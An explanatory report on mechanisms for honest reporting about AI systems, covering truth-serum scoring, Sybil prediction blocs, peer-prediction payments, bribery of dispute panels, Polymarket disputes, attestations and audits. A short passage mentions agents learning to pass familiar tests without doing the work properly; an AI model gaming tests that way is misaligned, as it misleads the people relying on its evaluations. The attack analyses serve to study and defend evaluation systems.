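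Witkowski and Parkes' robust version works with three or more people. To score Ann, the operator picks two other clients, Ben and Cal:

1. The operator takes Ben's prediction of how common successes will be, and moves it up if Ann reported a success or down if she reported a failure. The size of the move is Ben's prediction or its distance from 100%, whichever is smaller.
2. The operator scores this adjusted forecast against Cal's report. A forecast *y* earns 2*y* − *y*² if Cal reports a success and 1 − *y*² if he reports a failure.
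3. The operator scores Ann's own prediction against Cal's report in the same way and adds the two scores.

If Ben predicted 34% and Ann reports a success, the adjusted forecast is 68%. The scoring rule gives the highest average score to the forecast closest to what Ann believes, and a true report moves Ben's prediction toward that belief. In the example where the original method failed, a client who saw a success now averages 0.79 on the first score for reporting it and 0.66 for hiding it. No score is negative, so nobody has to pay a deposit.

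This version handles only two possible answers. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extends it to more, but still assumes that reporters start with the same beliefs and have no stake in the result.

### Does it make people more honest?

Weaver and Prelec gave people lists of names and terms and asked which ones they recognized. A third of the items were invented, so anyone who claimed to know many of them was lying or careless. Some participants also earned a bonus for every item they said they recognized. The table shows how many of the invented items people claimed to know.

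| How participants were paid | First experiment (133 people, 10-cent bonus) | Second experiment (117 people, 25-cent bonus) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay | 20% | 24% |
| Ordinary pay plus recognition bonus | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum plus recognition bonus | 14% | 16% |

The truth serum almost canceled the effect of the bonus, and people still recognized about as many real items as the group on ordinary pay. In another experiment with 70 people and a recognition bonus, those who had signed an oath to be truthful claimed to know 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% under the truth serum.

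However, the bonuses for lying were small. In the first experiment, claiming to recognize everything would have earned an extra $4.17, while people who believed the instructions could expect about $8.33 for honesty.

In the first experiment, however, the formula favored false answers in the group that had the recognition bonus but no truth serum. When the researchers scored this group's answers afterward, claiming to know an invented item earned 0.23 and denying it earned 0.08. Weaver and Prelec suggest that these participants may not have realized how much others were exaggerating, which would make the false answers surprisingly common. The formula could reward false reports about AI systems for the same reason if many reporters had a stake in the ranking and the honest ones didn't suspect it.

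Prelec and two co-authors also used the truth serum in an anonymous survey of US psychologists about questionable research practices. They invited 5,964 people, and 2,155 responded. They told one group that answers the truth serum scored as more honest would increase a donation to a charity of their choice. The other group knew only that there would be a donation. In the first group, 22.5% admitted stopping data collection early after getting the desired result, compared with 15.6% in the second, and 35% admitted presenting an unexpected finding as predicted, compared with 27%. Admissions of falsifying data were also higher, at 1.7% compared with 0.6%, but this difference could easily be chance because the survey covered ten practices. Few people are likely to confess to things they haven't done, so the higher rates probably reflect more honesty.

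But the psychologists may have responded to the announcement rather than the scoring. Prelec calls this approach the "intimidation" method. The same question arises in a much larger test by Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*. They asked 3,854 people to flip a coin five times and paid a cent for each reported head. Tails made up 43% of reports under ordinary pay and 47% under the truth serum, compared with the 50% expected from honest reports. The theory can't easily explain this improvement, because everyone knows how often a coin lands heads, and one person's flip gives no information about anyone else's. In a similar test with dice, showing people the scores for each option didn't make reports significantly more honest than just telling them about the method.

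The best evidence that the scores themselves matter comes from an experiment with only 27 participants. Weaver and Prelec paid them by the formula without explaining it or asking for honesty. Participants saw what each answer earned, and they claimed to know fewer invented items as the survey went on.

The Bayesian truth serum may not change people's answers to questions of opinion at all. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to replicate an earlier study by Schoenegger in which the method had changed the answers to four of seven philosophical and psychological questions. With 706 participants across four conditions, they found no significant difference between the method and ordinary pay on any of the seven, although one result missed their significance threshold by less than 0.00001. This is weak evidence about false outcome reports, because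 people had little reason to lie about these questions.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Predictions can also help an operator decide which answer is right. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. When they asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, 67% of people said yes, but people predicted on average that 77% would. The correct answer, "no", was thus more popular than predicted (33% against 23%). People who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect many others to get it wrong, while those who think it is Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree.

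Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It reduced errors most on state capitals, by 48%, and less on general knowledge, by 14%. It also helped art professionals price modern works. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that a $100,000 piece was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

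This could help with AI work that contains mistakes only experts notice. If 30 of 100 reviewers find a bug, and reviewers predicted on average that 15 would, the job counts as a failure under the rule, even though the other 70 approved it.

The Bayesian truth serum would be a poor way to rank whole systems, because it measures them against their reputations. Suppose clients expect system B to succeed on 90% of jobs and it succeeds on 85%, while they expect 70% from the lesser-known system A and it succeeds on 80%. A would rank higher because success is surprisingly common for it and surprisingly rare for B, even though B is the better system.

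### A bloc that lies about its predictions

Attackers can falsify their predictions as well as their answers. Prelec and colleagues warn that someone could help an answer win by predicting that few people will choose it, and they suggest using truth serum payments to discourage this.

Suppose a deployer wants the job with the bug to count as a success, so it adds 20 Sybil identities to the 100 honest reviewers. All 20 report a success but predict that only 1% of people will report one. The table also shows a larger bloc with less extreme predictions.

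| | No bloc | 20 identities predicting 1% | 30 identities predicting 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reporting success | 70% | 75% | 76.9% |
| Average predicted share | 85% | 71% | 76.7% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Failure | Success | Success |
| Information score for "success" | −0.19 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Information score for "failure" | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Bloc's combined total score | n/a | −45.6 | −4.1 |

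Both blocs change the result mainly through their predictions. The deployer would have needed 101 identities if they had reported successes but made the same predictions as everyone else. With predictions of 1%, 16 would be enough.

The 20 identities also reverse the incentive for honest reviewers. "Success" now has a higher information score than "failure", so a reviewer who finds the bug and expects the bloc to take part would earn more by reporting "success". Both information scores are positive because, as *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes, disagreement among predictions lowers their geometric mean, which raises the scores. A single prediction of 0% would make an information score infinite, so operators have to set a minimum prediction.

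The payments do punish the first bloc. Each member loses 2.89 points for its absurd prediction and earns only 0.62 for its answer. At $1 a point, the bloc would lose about $46, which would go to the honest reviewers. The larger bloc avoids most of the penalty because its prediction of 49% is much closer to the actual share. It loses about $4 and spends another $7.80 on 30 accounts, at the US price of 26 cents each. If the operator pays bonuses only to the top third of scorers, as in several of the experiments, neither bloc loses anything except its chance of a bonus.

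Using the median prediction instead of the average would stop both blocs, because the median would stay at 85%. The deployer would then need about 100 identities, and the accounts would cost $26. This estimate assumes that all the honest reviewers make the same prediction. If their predictions varied, a smaller bloc could succeed.

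## Reporters who profit from the ranking

The truth serum and most other payments for honesty are designed for reporters who care only about what the operator pays them. A deployer who gains $10,000 by passing a rival in the ranking will give up a few dollars in bonuses to do it. Larger payments can make honesty worthwhile again. There is a proof of how large they have to be, but it assumes that the other reporters are honest. No payment helps if the deployer controls what honest reporters see.

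### How large the payments must be

*Infochain* (Goel, van Schreven and colleagues, 2019) considers a web service that promises fast responses and gives refunds when it is slow. Only the clients know how fast the responses were, so every client has a reason to complain. Each client who complains gets a refund of *c* times the share of clients who complain. If *c* is $100 and three out of ten clients complain, each of the three gets $30.

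To counter this, the operator compares each client's report with a randomly chosen peer's report on the same question and pays

payment = *α* × (match / frequency − 1)

Here, match is 1 if the two reports agree and 0 if they don't, and frequency is how often other clients give that answer across all questions. Agreeing on a rare answer pays more than agreeing on a common one. The operator chooses the constant *α*, which sets the size of the payments.

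Suppose the service is good 95% of the time, and a client who got good service thinks there is a 96% chance that her peer did too. With ten clients and honest peers, she can expect the following:

| What the satisfied client reports | Expected payment | Expected refund |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.01*α* | $0 |
| "Bad" | −0.20*α* | $13.60 |

The refund for lying is small because hardly anyone else complains. Honesty pays better once *α* is above about $65. In general, Goel and colleagues prove that honesty is strictly the best choice, provided that the others are honest, if

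*α* > *c*(1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*) / (*nβ*)

where *n* is the number of clients, *γ* is the highest chance that any satisfied client gives to her peer being dissatisfied, and *β* is the least that lying costs a satisfied client when *α* is 1. In the example, *γ* is 0.04 and *β* is 0.21.

Although *α* is large, gains and losses nearly cancel out for honest clients. Goel and colleagues calculate that the average payment in this example is only 1.2% of the full refund *c* with ten clients, and 0.7% with 25. These figures are probably too low, because the calculation gives a dissatisfied client's peer only a 6% chance of being dissatisfied too. If 95% of clients are satisfied, and 96% of their peers are too, that chance must be 24%, as long as clients are interchangeable. The average payment then comes to about 13% of the full refund with ten clients and 7% with 25. This is still much less than the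 full refund the service would otherwise have to give every client.

The proof holds only if *β* is above zero, meaning that good service makes a client more confident that her peer also got good service, and if the operator knows how much clients gain by lying. There is also a second equilibrium, in which all ten clients complain. Their reports always match, but "bad" is the only answer anyone gives, so each payment is *α*(1/1 − 1) = 0. Each client also collects the full $100 refund, which she would lose by switching to honesty. Increasing *α* doesn't change this.

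Goel and colleagues suggest that a trusted party should check the service whenever the share of complaints passes a threshold. It would heavily fine anyone who complained falsely, and the threat alone could be enough to deter false complaints. Their companion paper, *Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives* (2020), shows that the bad equilibrium can also disappear if some clients are always honest. The experiments in the *Infochain* paper used simulated clients to measure the cost of computing the payments on Ethereum, so they don't show whether either remedy works with real clients.

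### What a ranking would have to pay

A's deployer needs 11 clients to report real failures as successes to overtake B and gain $10,000, so it can offer each of them up to $909. Suppose the ranking uses the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, with two clients inspecting each job and each seeing the result correctly 90% of the time. A client who has seen a failure then expects about 0.79 points more for reporting it than for hiding it. A point would have to be worth about $1,150 to outweigh a $909 bribe.

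At that price, an honest client earns an average of $236 per report. Two hundred reports on A would cost the operator about $47,000, nearly five times the $10,000 the deployer stands to gain. The web service in *Infochain* can pay for honest reports with the money it saves on refunds, but a ranking's operator has no such savings because the deployer's gain comes from customers.

Even a point worth $1,150 may not keep every client honest. If the deployer has already bought ten false reports, the two systems are tied and the eleventh false report is worth the whole $10,000. A point would then have to be worth about $12,700 to keep the eleventh client honest.

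The rule also does little about invented reports. An account that always reports "success" neither earns nor loses money on average when the ranking compares it with honest clients, so A's deployer will gladly run 67 such accounts if they bring in $10,000. Stopping this requires an entry fee, which would have to be about $770 per report to also deter the 13 invented failures against B.

Honest clients would have to pay the $770 fee too. Their average earnings would cover it only if a point were worth about $3,760, and an honest client who disagreed with her peer could then lose that amount on top of the fee. Someone who has just paid an AI system $20 to fix a program is unlikely to take that risk.

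### When the rated party controls what observers see

These payments all reward clients for reporting what they saw, so they can't correct for source manipulation, in which the deployer changes what clients see. Milionis and colleagues proved that a mechanism can make honesty strictly best only if different levels of quality always produce different distributions of observations. They call a source that meets this condition "identifiable".

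Whether a source is identifiable depends on how it can manipulate observations. In one of the paper's examples, a computer has to prove its location to observers who measure how long it takes to reply. It can delay its replies to seem farther away, but it can't seem closer. Suppose two observers are at kilometers 0 and 10 of a straight road. A computer at kilometer 4 can't pretend to be at kilometer 5, because it would have to seem 5 km from the observer at kilometer 10 instead of 6. But a computer at kilometer 12 can pretend to be at kilometer 15, because that makes it seem farther from both observers. Observers therefore have to surround every place where the computer might be.

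Another example is an internet connection, which its owner can slow down but can't speed up beyond its real capacity. Milionis and colleagues show that a mechanism can stop the owner from claiming more capacity than the connection has, as long as at least one observer can see the full speed. The mechanism can't stop the owner from claiming less.

Similarly, the deployer of an AI system can easily provide worse service than its best, but not better. If A's deployer gives likely reviewers an 85% system, their reports correctly show that it has one. But they don't show whether other customers get the same system, which is what users of the ranking need to know.

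### One honest observer

More encouragingly, Milionis and colleagues also prove that, when sources are identifiable, honesty is the only equilibrium of their mechanism if there is any chance that one observer is honest no matter what. Everyone else then has to consider that they might be compared with someone honest. The operator could run the honest observer itself.

The proof is less convincing than the result sounds, because it relies on honest groups earning more in total than less informative ones. That doesn't quite show that one member of a dishonest group would gain by becoming honest alone. The incentive could also be tiny. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one particular observer out of 100 is always honest. The chance of being compared with an honest observer is then about one in 10,000, so if honesty would earn an extra $1 in that case, it would earn an extra hundredth of a cent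 on average. The result assumes that observers have no outside incentive, and a one-cent bribe would be a hundred times larger than that gain.

Honest observers also have to outweigh dishonest ones when the deployer controls some of the accounts. Suppose A has 200 honest clients, of whom 160 report a success, and 67 fake clients that all report a success. The operator sees 227 successes in 267 reports. A system with an 85% success rate and 267 honest clients could easily produce the same reports, so the operator can't distinguish the two systems with any payment based on those reports. To get the correct 80%, the operator would have to know which 67 accounts to ignore.

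### Observers who react differently

Source manipulation is easier to detect if it affects some observers more than others. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026) studies landowners who earn credits for storing carbon in their soil. Several AI models estimate the carbon from the light the soil reflects. Most of them give higher estimates for dry soil, so a landowner can earn more by drying the ground before the measurement.

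Their formula for each model's reading is

reading = *θ* + *αs* + noise

where *θ* is the true amount of carbon, *s* is how much the landowner has dried the soil, and *α* (unrelated to the payment constant above) is how strongly the model reacts to drying. Ignoring the noise, suppose one model has an *α* of 1 and reads 30, while another has an *α* of 0.2 and reads 22. The only explanation that fits both readings is that *s* is 10 and the true amount is 20. If both models had an *α* of 1, they would both read 30, exactly as they would for undried soil with 30 units of carbon.

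Song and colleagues prove that a settlement rule based only on the reports can detect and deter this manipulation if and only if the models don't all have the same *α*. The proof covers rules that never pay an honest landowner less for having more carbon. If landowners can manipulate the measurement in several ways, the models have to differ in how they react to each one.

In simulations with eight models and real soil data, the usual ways of combining readings overestimated carbon by as much as 57% at the highest level of manipulation. The method that estimates drying and carbon together was off by −1.3% on average. But separating the two makes individual estimates much less accurate. With no manipulation, the typical error was 57%, compared with 24% for a weighted average.

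An operator could use the more accurate average and keep the deposit of any landowner whose report triggers a test for cheating. But a landowner who exaggerates by 20% would trigger the test only 7.7% of the time, compared with 5% for an honest landowner. The deposit would have to be $17,785 to deter a landowner who could gain $483 by exaggerating this much. An honest landowner would then lose an average of $889 per round in mistaken penalties, about a fifth of the $4,269 that the typical plot earns.

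The researchers tested the method on simulated moisture because no public dataset had wet and dry measurements of the same soil. They also found that if one party controls all eight reports, it can raise them by the same amount without being detected or penalized.

The same idea could work for AI systems, though Song and colleagues didn't test it. Suppose A's deployer gives a better system to accounts that often file reports, and the success rate on those accounts is 85.5%. A second group of testers looks like ordinary customers, so the deployer gives them the usual system, which succeeds 80% of the time. The gap between the groups reveals the manipulation, and the second group's results show what ordinary customers get.

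With 200 reports from each group and a 5% risk of a false alarm, a simple test would detect the gap about 43% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take around 580 reports from each group. With 200 reports per group, the deposit needed to deter a $10,000 gain would be about $26,500, and an honest deployer would lose an average of $1,300 to false alarms each time the operator ran the test.

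The test also fails if the deployer can recognize the second group. It can't detect a deployer that gives everyone the better system for a month, climbs the ranking and then switches back. During that month both groups use the same system and their reports are true, so only later reports can reveal the change.

### Bribes that may never have to be paid

A deployer can also bribe the people who settle disputes. Suppose a panel votes on whether one of A's tasks failed, and each member earns $10 for voting with the majority. The task did fail. A's deployer promises $11 to anyone who votes "succeeded", but only if "failed" wins.

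| What most others vote | Earnings for voting "failed" | Earnings for "succeeded", no bribe | Earnings for "succeeded", with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Failed" | $10 | $0 | $11 |
| "Succeeded" | $0 | $10 | $10 |

The deployer's promise makes voting "succeeded" pay more, whatever the others do. If everyone therefore votes that way, "succeeded" wins and the deployer pays nothing. Buterin (2015) credits the idea to Andrew Miller in *The P + epsilon Attack*, where *P* is the ordinary reward and epsilon is the small extra amount. The deployer has to convince voters that it would pay if the attack failed, which it can do by locking the money in a smart contract.

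This differs from a bribe that pays out only if the attack succeeds. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) analyzes that kind of bribe and bribes that pay anyone who follows the briber's instructions. In both cases, a successful briber has to pay.

The best remedy Buterin discusses is to make voters put down a deposit and lose more of it when they are in a large minority. If each of 100 voters can lose $1,000, the deployer has to promise more than $1,010 per vote, and needs about $50,000 to be sure of paying everyone if the attack narrowly fails. A successful attack would still be free, but fewer people could make the promise.

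Voters could also try to exploit the briber. If 51 vote "failed" and 49 vote "succeeded", the truth wins and the deployer has to pay the 49. But each of the 51 would earn more by switching sides, and if enough of them do, the lie wins. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a later forum post, argues that even the simplest voting scheme may be somewhat resistant to bribery, because other people can offer bribes too. A's deployer might have to outbid B's, which could make the attack expensive, but the result would then depend on who had more money.

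The Dasgupta-Ghosh rule has a similar weakness. If all of A's other clients always report "success", a client's expected payment is zero regardless of what she reports, so she loses nothing by lying. A's deployer could promise to compensate liars only if most clients stay honest. This promise costs the deployer nothing only if nearly everyone lies. If just 11 clients lie, A overtakes B, but each of the 11 still loses about $909 in expected payments, so the deployer has to compensate them.

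### The dispute over Zelenskyy's suit

Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events, settles disputed outcomes by a vote among people who may have a stake in the result. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, and the outcome stands unless somebody challenges it in time. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), people challenge only about 1.5% of proposals. A challenged proposal goes to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who vote in secret and lose some of their tokens if they vote against the majority. Nothing in this process prevents these voters from also betting on the result.

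In June 2025, Polymarket users were betting on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July. On June 24 he went to a NATO summit in a black blazer, collared shirt and suit pants. DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* gives both sides' arguments. The "yes" side pointed out that most media reports called it a suit, and said that under the rules, the bet depended on what the media believed. The "no" side said that the jacket was unusual, that he wore no tie, and that UMA voters had decided in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit.

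The "no" side won with about 93% of the voting power in each of three disputes, and total trading reached $242 million, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* quotes an anonymous user who called the result the biggest scam in Polymarket's history and accused large UMA holders of manipulating the vote. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News he had seen no evidence of collusion. He argued that token holders want an honest system because a manipulated one would make their tokens worthless.

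The "no" side made accusations too. The largest "yes" bettor had spent over $330,000 and stood to receive $13.4 million if "yes" won, according to Polymarket Guide's *Accusations from the "No" Side*. Critics suspected this bettor of timing the purchases around the summit, and possibly of submitting a new proposal eight minutes before the deadline to prolong the dispute. But this bettor lost, so the case doesn't show that the person with the most to gain controlled the vote.

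The 93% majority is weak evidence for either side. Voters lose money by disagreeing with the majority, and the decision in May gave them an obvious answer to agree on, whether or not they thought it was right. Either honest voters following precedent or a few large holders protecting their bets could have produced this result.

An earlier case offers better evidence of a wrong result. In March 2025, a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April had about $7 million in trading. UMA voters settled it as "yes" although there was no such agreement, and *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a security failure. CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* reports that one holder had accumulated over 1.3 million UMA tokens to attack the market. It also reports that nobody seemed to have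 made much money, which leaves the motive less clear than the error.

### Can the voters' stake protect the result?

Lambur's argument is weakest for small holders. Someone with 0.01% of the tokens bears only 0.01% of the loss if the tokens' value collapses, and their vote hardly affects whether it does. In *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, Newman shows that a similar effect makes it cheaper to bribe many small participants in a blockchain than usually estimated.

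Large holders have more to lose, but a few of them can control a vote. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, found that the five largest UMA wallets had 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 had over 65%, enough to pass a result. In June 2026, nine holders had half the voting power before a vote on whether an interim agreement between the US and Iran counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

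A change in August 2025 gave Polymarket more control by making it easier for the company to decide who may propose outcomes and how large their deposits must be, according to Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket's Response*. This may prevent some bad proposals, but UMA holders still voted on the Iran dispute.

Liu and colleagues propose a system that estimates, before each vote, how much someone could gain from a wrong result. It holds the vote only if the voters needed to control it have at least that much stake to lose. Anyone who thinks the vote was wrong can put down a deposit and appeal to a trusted reviewer, who can take the stake of those who voted incorrectly. The system also pays voters for checking the evidence. In simulations using past Polymarket disputes, these rewards came to $120 or less for 99% of the markets that met the stake requirement, under the researchers' middle estimate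 of checking costs.

A panel that settled disputes about AI tasks could use the same approach. If a false result is worth $10,000 and controlling the panel takes 51 of 100 equal votes, each voter has to stake about $197. That is far less than the payments needed to make clients' reports honest, because voters lose their stake only if the reviewer finds that they were wrong. But the reviewer has to be trusted and has to establish what happened on the task.

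The stake also has to match what a reporter could gain by lying, which is harder to estimate for a ranking than for a prediction market. Polymarket can estimate the gain from the total value of outstanding bets. The value of first place in an AI ranking depends on the deployer's future sales, which the deployer has reason to understate.

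## Checking reports against payments, attestations and audits

A reviewer deciding whether to take away someone's stake has to find out what happened on the task. Payment records, signed task records, hardware attestations and independent inspections can all help, but they prove very different things. Inspections prove the most, but they are also the most expensive, so the people running a ranking can usually pay for only a few. Whether a few are enough depends on how much a dishonest reporter stands to lose.

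### What each kind of evidence proves

| Evidence | What it proves | Who controls it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | Money moved between two accounts | The payment network and the owners of the accounts | About two cents in fees |
| Signed task record | The signers say that a job took place | The client and the deployer | Almost nothing |
| Hardware attestation | Certain code ran on certain data | The chip maker or cloud company | Several times the price of ordinary computing, or more |
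| Independent inspection | The result met the inspector's standard | The inspector | The inspector's time |

A deployer can easily fake customers by paying itself. If A's deployer opens 67 accounts and hires its own system from each, it gets the money back and loses little more than a dollar in fees. A payment also may not show who did the work, as with the ERC-8004 payments that all went to one escrow account.

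A signed task record also identifies the job. ERC-8004 reports can link to a task number or to the software tool the client used, but Xiong and colleagues found that at most 1.2% of reports on any chain had such a link without a payment proof, and the registry doesn't check the links. Requiring both parties to sign would have the same weakness as the authorizations in the Ethereum draft, because A's deployer could sign as both client and provider.

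Attestations rely on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator can't read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the processor computes a fingerprint of the code and data it has loaded, then signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Anyone can compare this fingerprint with that of the program that was supposed to run.

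In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used this method to test AI models. The model's owner and the auditor each load encrypted files into the environment, which runs the test and publishes a signed record linking the model, the test and the score. Neither party sees the other's files. Each answer the model later gives a customer can carry a similar record showing that it came from the tested model.

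Records like these would expose one form of source manipulation. If A's deployer gave likely reviewers a better model than it gave other customers, the fingerprints would differ. But the deployer could instead give everyone the same model and let it make several attempts only at likely reviewers' tasks. The fingerprint would reveal this only if it also covered all the software around the model.

The prototype was very slow, and processing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) with it cost $5.80, about 48 times the 12 cents it cost on an ordinary graphics processor. The difference was mostly because the prototype couldn't use graphics processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect a production version to cost about five times as much as ordinary processing. Users also had to trust Amazon, which supplied the hardware. Many clients can't get attestations at all. According to *Beyond Training* (2026),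 neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, two large services for using AI models, provides them with its models' answers.

An attested program can still give a wrong answer, and so can a re-run. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that always produces the same output from the same input, so other computers can repeat a job and compare the results byte by byte. This would catch a deployer that secretly used a smaller, cheaper model, but a faithful re-run repeats the original's mistakes. Somebody has to test a program to learn whether a coding assistant repaired it.

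Inspections also vary in quality. Chishti and colleagues rank automated code analysis below running tests, and running tests below review by an expert who tries to break the result. In their example, an agent with 30 expert-reviewed security audits is a better choice for security work than one with ten security audits checked by automated scanners and 500 debugging jobs, 92% of them successful. They also warn that agents can learn to pass familiar tests without doing the work properly, so the tests have to keep changing.

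### How many reports to audit

Suppose an auditor inspects a random 5% of reports and can always tell which are false. Anyone caught filing a false report loses a fixed amount, called the forfeit. The attack loses money on average if

forfeit > gain / (number of false reports × share audited)

With $10,000 to gain, the forfeit must be about $2,985 to deter 67 invented successes for A and about $15,385 to deter 13 invented failures for B. The table shows the forfeits needed at other audit rates.

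| Share of reports audited | Forfeit to deter 67 invented successes | Forfeit to deter 13 invented failures | Chance that all 13 escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $14,925 | $76,923 | 88% |
| 5% | $2,985 | $15,385 | 51% |
| 20% | $746 | $3,846 | 5% |
| 100% | $149 | $769 | 0% |

At a 5% audit rate, the auditor would catch at least one of the 67 invented successes 97% of the time. The operator could therefore deter that attack without large forfeits by banning any system caught with a fake success. But then A's deployer could try to get B banned by inventing successes for B. Inventing 45 would give it a 90% chance.

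Auditing failures more often than successes would help. If the auditor inspected 26% of failures and 5% of successes, a forfeit of $2,985 would deter both attacks. For 200 honest reports on each system, this would take about 35 inspections instead of 20. This scheme wouldn't protect against bribed clients, because A needs only 11 of them to report real failures as successes. Deterring them at a 5% audit rate would require a forfeit of $18,182.

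Audits of this kind also miss withheld failures and source manipulation, which involve no false reports.

### Do audits work better than peer prediction?

Audits can also motivate clients who have no stake in the ranking but would rather not spend time inspecting their results. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argued that occasional comparison with the ground truth motivates effort better than peer prediction does, and that adding peer prediction to audits can make them less effective. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument and its assumptions.

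Graders can agree on an easily observed signal, such as the length of an essay, without judging the essay's quality. Suppose half of all jobs finish within a minute, whether or not they succeed, and inspecting a job takes $1 of a client's time. Under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, at $50 a point, two honest clients of the 80% system earn an average of $10.24 each per job. If both instead report "success" whenever a job was fast, they always agree about the same job and earn an average of $25 each.

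If the operator audits some jobs and scores clients on them by the same rule, but against the auditor's findings, honest clients earn an average of $12.80 per audited job and clients who report on speed earn nothing. If unaudited jobs pay a flat fee, auditing 8% of jobs is enough to make inspection worthwhile, whatever the other clients do. If unaudited jobs pay by the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, the operator has to audit 57% before honest clients earn more than clients who all report on speed.

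Peer prediction makes honesty an equilibrium here, even without audits, because a client whose peer is honest earns more by inspecting the job. But clients earn even more if they all base their reports on speed instead.

Xu and colleagues object that the theorem keeps payments fixed. In the example, multiplying the payment for audited jobs by ten would cut the audit rate needed from 8% to 0.8%. They accept that this may not be possible, since few audits suffice only if penalties are harsh, and most real schemes can't make people pay them. They also object to the assumption that everyone who makes no effort sees exactly the same thing.

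In their own simulation, lazy workers made independent mistakes. At a moderate level of effort, Correlated Agreement motivated workers almost as well as auditing half of the tasks, and output agreement did better than auditing 60% of them. But the simulation assumed that workers honestly report what they see. Output agreement would do much worse if workers could all agree to say "success".

Even so, Xu and colleagues concede that signals that take little effort to obtain could be a serious problem. They give the example of people who judge an AI system's answers by how authoritative they sound, which is much easier than checking whether they are true. Clients of AI systems can easily do the same, so the case for audits seems stronger here than that for peer prediction alone.

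### What a reporter can afford to lose

A forfeit of $15,385 deters only someone who would have to pay it. The operator might be able to collect it from a well-known company, but an anonymous reporter can abandon the account and lose only the money already deposited. The operator would therefore have to collect $15,385 as a deposit before accepting each report.

Honest clients would also have to deposit $15,385 per report, because nobody knows in advance who is lying, and most people would not report on those terms. Deposits for 400 honest reports on A and B would total about $6.2 million. A client who could otherwise earn 5% a year on the money would give up about $15 for each week of waiting, on a task that cost only $20. If the auditor wrongly rejected 2% of honest reports, penalties would cost honest clients another $15 per report on average, and those whose reports were rejected would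 lose the full $15,385.

Deposits suit professional auditors better than people who report only once. *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for decentralized AI services, gives an example in which an auditor earns 6 units for each correct judgment and has a 50% chance of losing 8 for each wrong one. An honest auditor who is wrong 30% of the time earns an average of 3 units per judgment, while a malicious one loses 4. Over the example's working day of 1,440 judgments, the honest auditor is almost certain to make a profit, but someone who makes just one judgment has a 15% chance of losing 8 units. The malicious auditor's loss doesn't account for bribes, and a bribe of more than 7 units per judgment would make lying more profitable than honesty.

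Holding deposits in a ranking's own cryptocurrency adds another risk, which deposits in dollars avoid. *SoK* warns that a successful attack could lower the price of the token used for voting, which would make the next attack cheaper.

### Commitments and disputes

Reporters who can see each other's reports may copy them instead of inspecting anything. *SoK* also notes that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth after a large token holder has visibly backed something else. Commit-and-reveal prevents both problems by keeping reports secret until everyone has filed one:

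1. Each reporter combines her report with a secret random number and publishes a hash of the two, which is a short code that others can't work backward from.
2. After the deadline, she publishes the report and the number. Anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that she hasn't changed her report.

The random number is essential when there are only two possible reports. Without it, anyone could hash "success" and "failure" and see which matched.

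To avoid inspecting every report, some systems accept any report that nobody disputes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* reports that UMA, whose token holders settle Polymarket's disputes, allows between two hours and two days for a challenge, and that a vote takes another two to four days. *TAO* (2025), a system for checking AI computations, requires deposits from both the provider and the challenger. The loser forfeits some or all of its deposit, which makes baseless disputes expensive.

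Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes and 159,447 proposed outcomes in Polymarket's records. The low number of disputes could mean that nearly all the proposals were right or that few people were checking.

Systems like these may check too few reports. Suppose checking a report costs $5 and exposing a false one earns $100. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 5% of reports are false, so nobody has a financial reason to check while cheating stays below that level. *Proof of Sampling* (2024) cites an analysis that found most existing decentralized systems have this kind of equilibrium, in which participants do best by cheating some of the time. Random audits avoid it because they continue even when cheating is rare. Both *TAO* and *EigenAI* suggest paying for these audits with user fees.

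### When false reports agree

Neither deposits nor commit-and-reveal can stop people from agreeing on a lie beforehand. *InfiCoEvalChain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated such collusion in a system where many evaluators run the same test on an AI model. Evaluators stake a deposit and submit their scores by commit-and-reveal. The system then discards scores too far from the median and combines the rest. When evaluators were honest, it gave steadier results than repeated tests under a single setup in 22 of 25 comparisons.

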